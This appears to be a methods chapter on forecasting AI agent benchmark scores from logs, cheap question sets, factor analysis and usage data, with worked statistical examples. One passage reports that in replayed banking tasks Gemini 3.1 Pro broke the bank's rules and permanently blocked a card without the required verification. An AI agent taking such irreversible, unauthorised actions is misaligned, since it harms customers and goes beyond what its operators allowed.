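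Leaks can also occur before fitting. If the analyst picks log features because they correlate with the benchmark across all her models, the models she later leaves out have already influenced the score. Zhu avoids this by repeating all the preparation within each training group, including putting the benchmarks on a common scale. The study also tunes its settings on a second split inside the training group, because tuning on the test models would favour settings that happen to suit those models.

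A language model asked to predict a benchmark score can rely on scores it remembers from training. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* asked GPT-5.5 to estimate a model's score from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 3.50 points when the prompt gave the real names of models and benchmarks, and 4.70 when it didn't. With the names, GPT-5.5 could use what it remembered of public leaderboards. A language model that grades logs could also use remembered scores if the agent's name appears in the trajectory, so the analyst should remove names before grading.

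### Error and skill

Mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, whatever their direction:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|.

Here yᵢ is the benchmark score of left-out model i and ŷᵢ is the forecast. The error is in benchmark points, so it is easy to read, but it doesn't account for how hard the scores were to forecast. If every model scores between 70% and 74%, any forecast in that range is off by at most four points.

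Predictive skill, or Q², compares the forecasts with a lazy guess, the average score of the training models:

Q² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳᵢ)².

Here ȳᵢ is the training average with model i left out. Q² is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that does only as well as always predicting ȳᵢ, and negative for one that does worse. In this invented example, the analyst leaves out each of five models in turn.

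| Model | Actual score | Average of the other four | Forecast from release date | Forecast from a general index | Forecast from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 65 | 52 | 45 | 46 |
| B | 50 | 62.5 | 45 | 53 | 45 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 68 | 55 | 66 |
| D | 70 | 57.5 | 62 | 74 | 72 |
| E | 80 | 55 | 67 | 74 | 71 |
| MAE | | 15.0 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Q² | | 0 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

The squared errors add up to 182 for the log forecasts and 1,562.5 for the baseline guesses, so Q² is 1 − 182/1,562.5 = 0.88. Adding 20 points to every log forecast would lower Q² to −0.40 but leave the correlation with the actual scores unchanged, so only Q² of the two can test a claim about the level of scores.

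Q² slightly overstates predictive skill in small samples. Leaving out a weak model raises the average of the rest, so guessing that average misses the weak model's score by more than a fixed guess of 60 would. Against that fixed guess, the forecasts from logs would have a skill of 0.82. Like a correlation, Q² also rises when the models cover a wider range, so it is best reported with the MAE.

### What a log score has to beat

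The log score has a high Q² of 0.88 and clearly beats release date, but it predicts less accurately than the general index. When each rival's squared errors replace those of the baseline guess in the Q² formula, the log score's skill is 0.61 relative to release date and −0.64 relative to the index.

The index must exclude the benchmark that the analyst wants to forecast. A published index may well include it, so she may need to recompute the index without it. The third predictor to compare with the log score is a handful of results from quick benchmarks, which a company can often run on a new model in an afternoon. The analyst must use the same training and test models for all of these predictors as for the log score. Otherwise, one predictor could look better only because its test models were easier to predict.

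### One general score or several

Zhu's study gives realistic values for some of these baselines. It mainly tests whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything that other benchmarks miss. The data come from the 6 July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Filtering for missing scores reduced 548 configurations to 421 and left twelve benchmarks. Four are economic: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line work), τ²-Bench (agents that use tools) and τ³-Banking (banking workflows). The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

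Before looking at the data, Zhu wrote down four hypotheses with numerical thresholds, one of them in two parts. According to the study's own file records, this plan predates the data download by 59 minutes.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of the variation the benchmarks share | 74.5%, passed |
| That factor follows release date | R² of at least 0.30 | 0.505, passed |
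| Removing the date trend shrinks its share | By at least 15 points | 14.9 points, failed |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | A separate factor under a preset rule | Only one factor overall, failed |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | 95% interval above zero, and most of the four improve | Gain of 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055), passed |

In the first failure, the drop missed the threshold by a tenth of a point. Its interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop or with one twice the threshold. Under the original plan, which called for one row per model instead of one per configuration, the drop was 24.1 points and would have passed. Zhu reported the failure anyway. The threshold itself was not well founded because, as Zhu acknowledges, it came from a misreading of Kearns's thesis.

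The second failure is more informative. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu compared the strength of each factor with what random numbers would produce in a table of the same size. In the raw scores, only the first factor passed its cutoff, with a strength of 9.53 against 1.79. The second had a strength of 0.91 against a cutoff of 1.57. Removing the date trend still left only one factor. When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, but so did a hard coding test and a test of broad knowledge, so "economic" would be a doubtful name for it.

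For the prediction test, Zhu forecast the scores on each economic benchmark from the other eleven benchmarks. The table gives the average results for the four economic benchmarks. R² is essentially Q², and the error is the root mean squared error, in standard deviations of the benchmark.

| Information used | R² | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 0.459 | 0.741 |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 0.771 | 0.474 |
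| First factor only | 0.110 | 0.950 |
| Three factors | 0.808 | 0.433 |
| Three factors and details of the model | 0.800 | 0.438 |

The plain average is a strong baseline, and using three factors reduces its mean squared error by 0.037, or about 9%. The reduction was almost the same (0.038) after Zhu cut the data to 89 distinct models, and it stayed positive with two, four or five factors. Predictions improved clearly for three of the four economic benchmarks, but for τ²-Bench the interval for the improvement included zero.

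The two tests appear to disagree because they require patterns of different strength. A pattern counts as a separate factor only if it is stronger than anything random data would produce, which is hard to show with 96 configurations. A much weaker pattern can still make forecasts slightly but consistently more accurate. Using three factors also improved forecasts of the eight non-economic benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, so the extra information isn't specifically economic. One number seems to miss a little of what the twelve benchmarks measure, and about as much for the economic benchmarks as for the others.

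The result also depends on the forecasting method. The gain of 0.037 comes from ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of the predictors and keeps the weights small. Another linear method gave a gain of 0.036. With two methods based on decision trees, using three factors increased the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. A decision tree sorts the training models into groups with yes-or-no questions about their scores, then predicts the average of the group. It has to approximate a straight line with steps, and each training set had only about 77 configurations for estimating those steps.

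The trees probably also did worse because they have trouble combining the factors. The first factor alone predicts badly, which suggests that a model's general level is spread over all three. A weighted sum can recover that level, but a tree's series of yes-or-no questions does so poorly. Given the plain average, which captures the general level in one number, the trees did nearly as well as ridge regression (errors of 0.49 and 0.53 against 0.47). With three factors, their errors rose to roughly 0.7. So the reversal looks more like a weakness of trees on small samples than evidence that the extra information is absent. Still, the plan hadn't fixed a method, and a gain that appears only with linear methods is modest.

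Of the four splits, this was a random one. The training group still included relatives of the test models, along with both older and newer models. When Zhu held out one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors, and the regression was still fitted to the training models' scores on the held-out benchmark. Zhu notes that removing all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a stricter test.

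Zhu recommends running both tests on any new benchmark, and an analyst could also run them on a log score. The tests would check whether the score forms a factor with the benchmarks it should resemble, and whether several factors predict it better than one index does. The analyst would also need to compare the score's own predictions with the baselines in the table. On this leaderboard, a log score that predicted economic benchmarks with a Q² of 0.6 would beat release timing but fall well short of a simple average.

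### Forecasting new releases

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* comes closer to the situation of a company facing a new model. It collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, a table with only 23.3% of its cells filled, and built a method called BenchPress to fill in the rest. BenchPress first converts percentages to log-odds, which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%, and puts every benchmark on the same scale. It then predicts the score x of model m on benchmark b as

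x̂ = x̄ + (x̄_m − x̄) + (x̄_b − x̄) + u_m · v_b.

Here x̄ is the overall average, x̄_m is the model's average and x̄_b is the benchmark's average. The last term multiplies two numbers for the model by two for the benchmark and allows for models that are unusually good at certain kinds of test. When a random third to half of each model's scores were hidden, the median error in predicting them was about 4.6 points. Guessing the benchmark's average instead was off by about 10 points.

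The release-order test used 27 models released between about the time of DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and GPT-5.1 (November 2025). To predict each model's scores, BenchPress used only data from earlier models and a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five, and 2.57 with ten.

These figures make the method look more accurate than it is, because the study counts each revealed score as a prediction with no error. The average model in the table has 31 scores. If ten are revealed, the median of all 31 errors is the sixth smallest of the 21 actual prediction errors, which is near their 25th percentile. If five are revealed, it is the eleventh smallest of 26, which is closer to their true median. Much of the apparent improvement from revealing ten scores instead of five could come from this way of counting.

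Information also leaks into the test in two smaller ways. The cutoff applies to model release dates, so an older model's score on a newer benchmark could still be in the training data. The study chose the method and its settings using the full table, including the 27 targets. This probably didn't matter much, since two numbers per model still worked best in log-odds when the study held out the newest 17 models as a block.

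A bigger limit is that all 27 models had more than 20 published scores, while a log score would be most useful for models that few people have tested. Forecasts for the newest third of the 84 models were also significantly better when BenchPress was trained on the middle third than when it was trained on the oldest, so a company would need to keep updating the table. On the study's August 2026 update, which has 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error for randomly hidden scores was 4.43 points.

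For a company with a tight budget, the study suggests five cheap benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500 and AIME 2026. Together they predict the rest of a model's published results with a median error of 4.55 points. The true error may be larger, because that figure counts the five known scores as perfect predictions and the study chose the benchmarks on the same table it used to test them. Even if the error is a few points larger, these five benchmarks are the alternative to compare with any log score proposed as a cheap substitute for testing.

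### A hundred cheap questions

Song and colleagues' method, PACE, forecasts a model's score on an agent benchmark from its answers to 100 questions selected from 19 benchmarks that are cheap to run. Their results make it less certain that logs have an advantage for coding agents, where an advantage seems most likely because a multiple-choice test can't show how a model recovers from a failed command. PACE avoids the lasso's overfitting by scoring each question separately, on how well it tracks the target and how much it reveals about differences between models in general.

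Song and colleagues estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $1.19 per task, so a full run of SWE-bench Verified costs about $595. The 100 questions cost less than 1% of that. Averaged over four agent benchmarks, PACE predicted the scores of left-out models with an MAE of 3.80 points and put about 84% of pairs of models in the right order. With only 25 questions, the MAE was 4.02 points.

| Agent benchmark | MAE, in points | Rank correlation | Highest possible Q² |
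|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (web research) | 5.77 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 2.09 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (bugs with images) | 2.23 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| SWT-bench (writing tests) | 5.12 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

The paper doesn't report Q², but the last column gives an upper limit on it, calculated from the paper's ordinary correlations between forecasts and results. SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error and also the lowest limit. The 14 models evidently have similar scores on that benchmark, which makes small errors easy to achieve.

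Song and colleagues left out one model at a time, but 11 of the 14 models share a family with another model in the set, as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 do. The results therefore don't show how well PACE would predict scores for a model from a new family. All four agent benchmarks also used the same harness. The paper compares PACE with other ways of choosing questions and with running a random part of the agent benchmark, but not with predictions from release date or a plain average of the cheap benchmarks. Zhu's results suggest the plain average would be hard to beat.

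A forecast can also be accurate without measuring the skill that the benchmark tests. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix bugs described in text, yet 63 of the 100 questions selected to predict its scores come from visual puzzles and tests of understanding web pages. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the strongest models well. Most models could already answer the simpler coding questions, so those were less useful for telling models apart. A developer who trained a model on visual puzzles could raise its predicted score without making it any better at fixing bugs.

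Log features could fail in the same way. If an agent's use of "we" happened to be correlated with benchmark scores among current models, that feature would predict scores well only until a developer changed the model's writing style.

### A contest where public scores predicted nothing

A forecast can fail because the results being predicted are mostly noise. In late 2025, 149 teams registered for a contest to build agents for industrial maintenance. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) compared the teams' scores on public tasks with their scores on hidden ones. On the execution track, where teams improved how an agent carries out a fixed plan, the correlation was −0.13. Patel and colleagues conclude that public scores on this track do not predict hidden performance.

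Only 13 of the 149 teams are in that comparison. With 13 teams, a correlation of −0.13 has a confidence interval of about −0.64 to 0.45, which does not rule out moderate agreement. The published p-value of 0.71 fits 11 teams better than 13, so the comparison may include only the 11 teams with scores on both tracks. For the planning track, the main text reports a correlation of 0.69 for 20 teams, but the appendix reports 0.62, with a p-value that also fits 11 teams.

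A narrow range of scores probably explains much of the result. Each phase had 11 tasks, marked pass or fail, so one task was worth nine points. The 13 teams had only five different public scores between them, with an average of six passes. Suppose all the teams had been equally good, with the same 55% chance of passing every task. Luck alone would then have produced about six different scores, so the observed spread is no evidence that the teams differed at all. (Real tasks vary in difficulty, which would reduce the spread from luck somewhat.)

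The contest's rules also kept real differences between teams small. Every team had to use the same model, Llama 3 70B, and could change only the code around it. The organisers then took each team's best public submission, out of as many as 50 attempts, which favours lucky runs. The leader on the public tasks fell from 73% to 45% on the hidden ones, while two other teams rose from 45% to 64%.

On the planning track, where teams rewrote the agent's planning instructions, the test was just as short but the public scores varied more. Twenty teams had eight different scores, a little more than luck would produce, and their correlation with the hidden scores was 0.69 (interval 0.36 to 0.87). This fits the idea that the execution scores varied too little to predict anything, but doesn't prove it.

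A change in the type of task is a less convincing explanation. Patel and colleagues say the hidden tasks cover unseen kinds of equipment, but those they list are mostly variations on the public ones. One public task is to summarize events for a particular chiller in June 2020, and its hidden counterpart covers the first week of the same month.

Public scores are sometimes a better guide. *KohakuRAG* (2026) describes a contest for systems that answer questions from documents. The ten teams with the highest public scores had private scores 0.032 lower on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with a drop of 0.011 for all teams. One of the ten fell 12 places, but most remained competitive.

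The AssetOpsBench result shows why an analyst should check the reliability of her benchmark before attributing a failed forecast to the logs. If an 11-task score had a reliability of 0.2, even a log score that measured the right ability perfectly would correlate with that score at only √0.2, or about 0.45. Raising the reliability to 0.7 would take roughly 100 tasks. The result doesn't show that benchmarks fail to rank models, because all the teams used the same model.

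## Measuring what recorded agent steps add to benchmark scores

A buyer comparing agents usually has their benchmark scores already, so scoring the logs is worth the extra work only if it improves the forecast. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does on 15 models from eight families, using 1,451 recorded runs of a banking agent. Scores from the logs predicted task results far better than benchmarks did. But the log scores and the results came from the same runs, which accounts for an unknown part of the advantage.

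### Seven benchmark scores and seven operations

The tasks are simulated customer-service conversations from τ-Banking, which Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) introduced in *τ-Knowledge*. A language model plays the customer. The agent has to search about 700 documents for the bank's rules and for some of the tools it needs. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules and the transaction history require it to cancel the card instead. The agent succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the right state. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), a program checks this without an AI judge in 96 of the 97 tasks. The highest success rate Shi and colleagues found was 25.5%, from GPT-5.2.

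Guo and colleagues gave each model two profiles. One consists of scores on seven abilities, measured outside the banking environment.

| Ability | Test |
|---|---|
| Task understanding | MultiChallenge (long conversations) |
| Information selection | MRCR (finding the right passage in a very long text) |
| Knowledge use | MMLU-Pro |
| Context integration | LongBench v2 (questions about long documents) |
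| Reasoning | GPQA Diamond and the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam |
| Self-monitoring | How well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers |
| Constrained expression | IFBench (following precise instructions about the output) |

The other profile comes from the logs and scores seven operations. Goal interpretation means keeping to what the customer asked for. State tracking means using new information correctly. Planning means putting the steps in a workable order, and action selection means choosing the right tool or reply. Progress monitoring means knowing what is done, pending or blocked. Recovery means correcting an earlier error, and termination means stopping, continuing or handing over at the right point.

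A language model scored each run in two passes. It first wrote a contract for the task, listing the goal, the constraints, the required actions and the acceptable end states, and then compared the run with that contract. An operation scored 1 if the agent met every requirement, 0.5 if it partly met them, and 0 if it failed or left something out. An operation got no label if the run gave no opportunity to judge it. For example, recovery could not be judged in a run without errors.

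An agent that freezes the lost card instead of cancelling it might get 1 each for goal interpretation and planning, 0.5 each for state tracking and progress monitoring, 0 each for action selection and termination, and no label for recovery. The six labels average 0.5, or 50 on a 100-point scale. A model's overall operation score is the average of these figures over its runs.

### How much the logs improve the forecast

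Guo and colleagues then predicted each model's average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 100, leaving out one model family at a time.

| Information used | Rank correlation | Average error, in points | Q² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the training models | | 8.46 | 0 |
| Benchmarks | 0.416 | 6.91 | 0.382 |
| Operations | 0.693 | 4.83 | 0.702 |
| Both | 0.776 | 4.63 | 0.733 |

Benchmarks alone predict better than guessing the average, but they rank the models only roughly correctly. Adding the operation scores raises Q² from 0.382 to 0.733, and this increase is the incremental validity of the logs. Adding benchmarks to the operation scores raises Q² much less, from 0.702 to 0.733.

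Even that small gain depends on how the study set the penalty on large weights in its ridge regression. Guo and colleagues fixed the penalty after trying several values on all 15 models. When they instead chose it within each training group, operations alone had an average error of 4.84 points, almost the same as with the fixed penalty, but adding benchmarks raised the error to 6.07. Benchmarks alone had an error of 7.80, only slightly better than guessing the average.

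The comparison may also underrate benchmarks. Guo and colleagues estimated the regression's seven weights from only 12 to 14 models, and they didn't compare its forecasts with a plain average of the benchmark scores, which was a strong predictor in Zhu's data. Their published figures allow that comparison for the overall operation score but not for reward. The regression's forecasts have a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the observed operation scores, while the plain average reaches 0.50. With 100 selected questions, Song and colleagues achieved an average rank correlation above 0.80 on four other agent benchmarks, although they held out single models rather than whole families. Small sets of selected questions can probably predict agent results better than these seven scores did.

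### The gap between predicted and observed execution

Guo and colleagues also used the benchmarks to predict the operation scores. They call a model's observed score minus its predicted score its capability realization gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the largest gap, despite having the third-highest average on the seven benchmarks. A regression fitted without Google's models predicted an overall operation score of 68.5 for it, the highest prediction for any of the 15 models. Its observed score was 54.8, the second lowest. The gap of −13.7 points is about three times the size of the average error of 4.5.

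| Operation | Q² of the benchmark forecasts | Gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Action selection | 0.437 | −13.0 |
| Planning | 0.411 | −10.1 |
| State tracking | 0.357 | −9.6 |
| Goal interpretation | 0.288 | −15.5 |
| Progress monitoring | 0.260 | −17.0 |
| Recovery | 0.175 | −16.3 |
| Termination | 0.151 | −14.4 |

Benchmarks predict termination and recovery worst, perhaps because none of the seven tests requires a model to act, fail and decide what to do next. Recovery scores are also likely to be noisier, since they come only from runs in which something went wrong.

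The better forecasts are also unreliable. For individual operations, the rank correlation between forecasts and results is only 0.10 to 0.32. For the overall operation score, Q² is 0.37, but about three quarters of the improvement over guessing the average comes from MiniMax M3, which has both the lowest benchmark average and the lowest operation score. Over the other 14 models, Q² is 0.13.

Gemini may not have the unused abilities that the term "capability realization gap" implies. Some of the benchmark scores are public results obtained with their publishers' settings, so those runs may have used more reasoning effort than the banking runs. The banking tasks may also require something that the seven benchmarks don't measure.

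The regression can also create gaps. Claude Fable 5 has the highest benchmark average, but its predicted operation score ranks only eleventh, which gives it a gap of +8.0. One likely reason is its very high self-monitoring score. With the Claude models left out, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model in the training group with a similar score, so the regression probably learned from Gemini's poor result to associate good self-monitoring with poor execution. That would have lowered Claude Fable 5's predicted score and widened its gap.

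Guo and colleagues checked whether the gaps recur by dividing 93 tasks into groups of 37 and 56, with no scenario in both, and repeating the analysis in each. The models' overall gaps had a rank correlation of 0.80 between the groups (interval 0.30 to 0.84), and the median correlation over 20 other divisions was 0.76. The overall gaps are therefore unlikely to be due to luck on particular tasks. But both groups share benchmark scores, a harness and an automatic scorer, and a consistent error in any of these would also recur. For recovery, the correlation in the first division was 0.01.

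Restarting three models at the same saved points in 18 tasks gives better evidence that Gemini behaves differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the bank's rules at least once in six of the tasks, GLM-5.2 in three and Claude Fable 5 in one. In a stolen-card case, Gemini permanently blocked the card without the required verification in every repetition. These results suggest that some of Gemini's shortfall is real, although the researchers had already inspected some of the cases and used AI raters.

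In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, changing a single step in a run had little effect on the reward. They restored saved runs of three models, damaged or repaired one piece of content, such as a plan or the name of a tool, and let the model continue. The average reward didn't change in 12 of the 17 sets of cases. Repairing a tool name turned one failure into a success, but not when they repeated the repair. The experiment covered only 38 cases from 13 tasks, so it could have missed moderate effects. Still, it gives little reason to think that fixing one bad step would usually make a failed run succeed.

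### When the log score and the result share a run

The agent that froze the lost card gets 0 for action selection. Its mistake also leaves the database in the wrong state, so the task reward is 0 as well. The operation score therefore partly describes the result it is supposed to predict. The contract adds to this overlap because it lists required actions and acceptable end states, and the reward depends on much the same things. Leaving out whole families doesn't remove the overlap, since each left-out model's operation scores still come from the runs whose reward the regression predicts. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they measured prediction only within this set of runs.

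Luck also gives the operation scores an advantage over the benchmark scores, because a lucky run can raise both the operation score and the reward but can't affect a benchmark score measured on another day. Each model attempted each task about once, so if a model passes a quarter of 97 tasks, its average reward has a standard error of up to 4.4 points from chance alone. Shared luck of that size could account for as much as 0.18 of the 0.32 difference in Q² between operations and benchmarks.

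Guo and colleagues hid the reward and the model's identity from the scorer, so it couldn't copy the result. But a scorer that reads a whole run can often infer whether the agent succeeded. The scoring prompt also included how the run ended and some "outcome anchors", which the published excerpts don't define.

*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to keep the two measurements separate. In each run, an agent wrote a software test to detect a known bug. The visible result was whether the test ran and failed on the faulty code, as it should. The hidden result was whether the test passed after the real fix and still failed after an unrelated change. Only 16.6% of the 1,255 runs met the hidden standard. Five versions of the Qwen3 model then rated each run without seeing the fix or either result.

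The largest judge, with 32 billion parameters, improved predictions of the hidden result by 0.050 AUC (interval 0.020 to 0.081) over a forecast based on the visible result and the run's cost. The four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters added nothing clearly above zero. When the forecast also included eight simple measures, such as the number of file reads and test runs, the largest judge's improvement fell to 0.020, and a stricter interval included zero. The logs therefore contained extra information about the hidden result, but the simple measures captured most of it.

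Giving the large judge the visible result raised the AUC of its ratings from 0.728 to 0.831. A scorer that has access to a run's outcome can therefore appear much better at rating runs than it is. These figures compare runs rather than models, and 91% of the successes came from two code repositories, so they can't show how much of the banking result would remain under a similar test.

A direct test for models would use operation scores from one set of tasks to predict reward on another. Guo and colleagues could have done this with their split of 37 and 56 tasks, but they don't report it. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) ran a similar test on retail tasks in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*. They predicted each held-out model's success from a benchmark score and the task's complexity. Adding measures from the model's runs on other tasks lowered R² from 0.152 to 0.083. This is weak evidence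 against log scores, because the study had only six models and gave no interval for the change, but the test is closer to the forecast a buyer needs.

Log features can also fail to explain why some runs succeed more than others when the same model attempts the same task. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) compared three runs of each model on each of 32 program-optimization tasks. None of the four features chosen in advance, including whether the agent restored an earlier version of its work, was clearly related to reward.

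The banking study is therefore good evidence that operation scores can describe where agents went wrong in the recorded runs. It is much weaker evidence about tasks the agents haven't attempted, and it covers only one domain.

### Locating models by the actions they find likely

*Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura et al., 2026) avoids shared runs by using recordings of other models. At each step of a recorded run, the new model is given the history so far, and the method measures the probability it assigns to the recorded next action. For example, a recorded agent in a simulated kitchen picks up an apple and then opens the fridge. The probability the new model assigns to opening the fridge shows how likely it would be to do the same, without it having to act in the kitchen.

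Let ℓ_is be the logarithm of the probability that model i gives to recorded action s, and let ℓ̄_i be its average over all M actions. The distance between models i and j is

D(i, j) = √[(1/M) Σ ((ℓ_is − ℓ̄_i) − (ℓ_js − ℓ̄_j))²].

Suppose model A's log-probabilities for three actions are −0.5, −1 and −3, and model B's are −1.5, −2 and −4. B assigns every action a lower probability, but subtracting each model's average gives 1, 0.5 and −1.5 for both, so the distance between them is zero. Model C, with −3, −1 and −0.5, has the same average as A but ranks the actions in the opposite order. Its distance from A is about 2.0.

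The map covers 100 open-weight models in the same harness. The recordings are 500 runs, containing 10,388 actions, by two of these models on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Fujikawa and colleagues predicted each model's success rate from the results of the other 99. They either averaged the results of its nearest neighbours on the map or fitted a ridge regression to all the centred log-probabilities. The target models ran the test tasks, which were separate from the recorded ones, so that the researchers could check the predictions. These Q² values are calculated from the study's published errors.

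| Test environment | Model size | Nearest neighbours | Ridge regression | Ridge regression and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (new household tasks) | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| MiniWoB++ (small web tasks) | 0.42 | −0.05 | 0.31 | 0.41 |

The map works best in the environment that supplied the recordings. On new household tasks, the nearest-neighbour forecasts correlate at 0.88 with actual success rates, compared with 0.63 for forecasts from model size. On the web tasks, the nearest-neighbour forecasts are no better than guessing the average, and model size predicts better than either map-based method. To use the map, a company would probably need recordings that resemble its own work.

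The map also reflects how models act. Fujikawa and colleagues directly measured the difference in behaviour between each of the 28 pairs of eight models, and ranking the pairs by map distance gave nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.95). In ALFWorld, neighbours on the map chose more similar sequences of actions than models with similar success rates did. The similarity remained, though weaker, when neighbours had to come from different model families. The distances are unreliable as absolute amounts because they typically imply a difference in behaviour 7.5 times too large.

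Fujikawa and colleagues forecast each model's success using data from all the other models, so a model's close relatives could help to predict it. Family membership alone predicted poorly, with a correlation of 0.46 in ALFWorld, but near-copies may have helped the nearest-neighbour method. They compared the map with size, family and average log-probability as predictors, but not with benchmark scores. The study therefore shows that the map can predict success on new tasks, but not that it adds anything for a buyer who already has benchmark results.

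In principle, a company could use its existing logs as the recordings and place a new model on the map before giving it any work. It would need the probabilities that the model assigns to text it didn't write. Some commercial services don't provide these, so the study includes only open-weight models. A company evaluating a closed model through such a service would need the developer to calculate them.

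## Reading capability from ordinary use

In the banking and kitchen studies, researchers chose the tasks and could check the results. Researchers can do neither with product logs, but Anthropic has used them to estimate a time horizon for one of its models. A formal test has also measured that model's time horizon, so we can compare the two results.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled contractors attempt software tasks under roughly the same conditions as the agents, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Each model then tries every task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,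 write the curve for model j as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α_j − β_j log₂ t,

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, α_j sets the overall height of the curve and β_j is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power α_j/β_j.

For example, a model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6 would complete 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

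The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A 50% success rate is also an average, and the agent's chances on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

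Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data for 26 models and 228 tasks. For 29% of the tasks, the task length is an expert's estimate because METR had no usable completion times. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

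METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Usage logs are a tempting substitute in this range because users keep bringing long tasks that evaluators don't have to design or pay for.

### A time horizon from usage logs

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a million chats from Claude.ai and a million records from Anthropic's API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. All came from one week in November 2025. Most used Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to a summary by Anthropic (2026).

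Appel and colleagues matched each record to an entry in O*NET, a US catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation, such as "modify software to correct errors". Claude then read the record, estimated how long a person would need to do the work without AI, and judged whether the task had succeeded. For each occupational task, Appel and colleagues averaged the time estimates and the success judgments separately. They then plotted success against human time and fitted a straight line for each of the two products. The horizon is the human time at which the line crosses 50% success.

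| Source of the estimate | 50% point for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | About 2 hours |
| API records | 3.5 hours |
| Chats | About 19 hours, by extrapolation |

In the API records, success fell from around 60% on tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more, so the task length at which success reaches 50% lies within the data. Success in chats fell much more slowly as tasks got longer.

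Even the API figure depends on how the data are weighted. A fitted line always passes through the average of its data, and the average API record had a human time of 1.7 hours and a success rate of 49%. A falling line fitted to individual records would therefore cross 50% below 1.7 hours. The published line presumably crosses at 3.5 hours because it weights rare and common occupational tasks equally. The choice of weights thus determines whether the logs suggest a longer or shorter horizon than METR's two hours.

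Mostly the same model produced both the 3.5-hour and 19-hour figures, so the difference must come largely from the users, the products, the tasks and how the line was fitted.

### Why the figures differ

METR assigns a fixed set of tasks, while users choose what to bring. Suppose a model succeeds 70% of the time on 40 tasks and 10% of the time on 60 others of the same length. A benchmark of all 100 would record 28 + 6 = 34 successes, or 34%. Users have a fair idea of what works, so suppose they bring all 40 of the easier tasks but only ten of the harder ones. The logs would then show 28 + 1 = 29 successes on 50 tasks, or 58%. Tasks of this length would fall within the model's 50% horizon according to the logs but beyond it according to the benchmark.

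Logged success can also fall when a model improves. If a new version completes 30% of the 60 harder tasks instead of 10%, users may start bringing it all of them. The benchmark score would rise from 34% to 46%, but logged success would fall from 58% to 46%. Appel and colleagues similarly warn that a better model will not necessarily do better on their plot.

There is some evidence that people bring more demanding work over time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the estimated value of the average session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%.

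A productivity experiment shows how strongly developers select which tasks to do with AI. METR (2026) asked 57 developers to submit tasks, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Among those who had taken part in an earlier study, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the missing tasks were the ones where AI would have helped most. A product's logs would include all those tasks, so the same preference would raise the success rate in the logs. Random assignment, or replaying the same requests to several models, makes comparisons between models fairer but can't recover tasks that nobody submitted.

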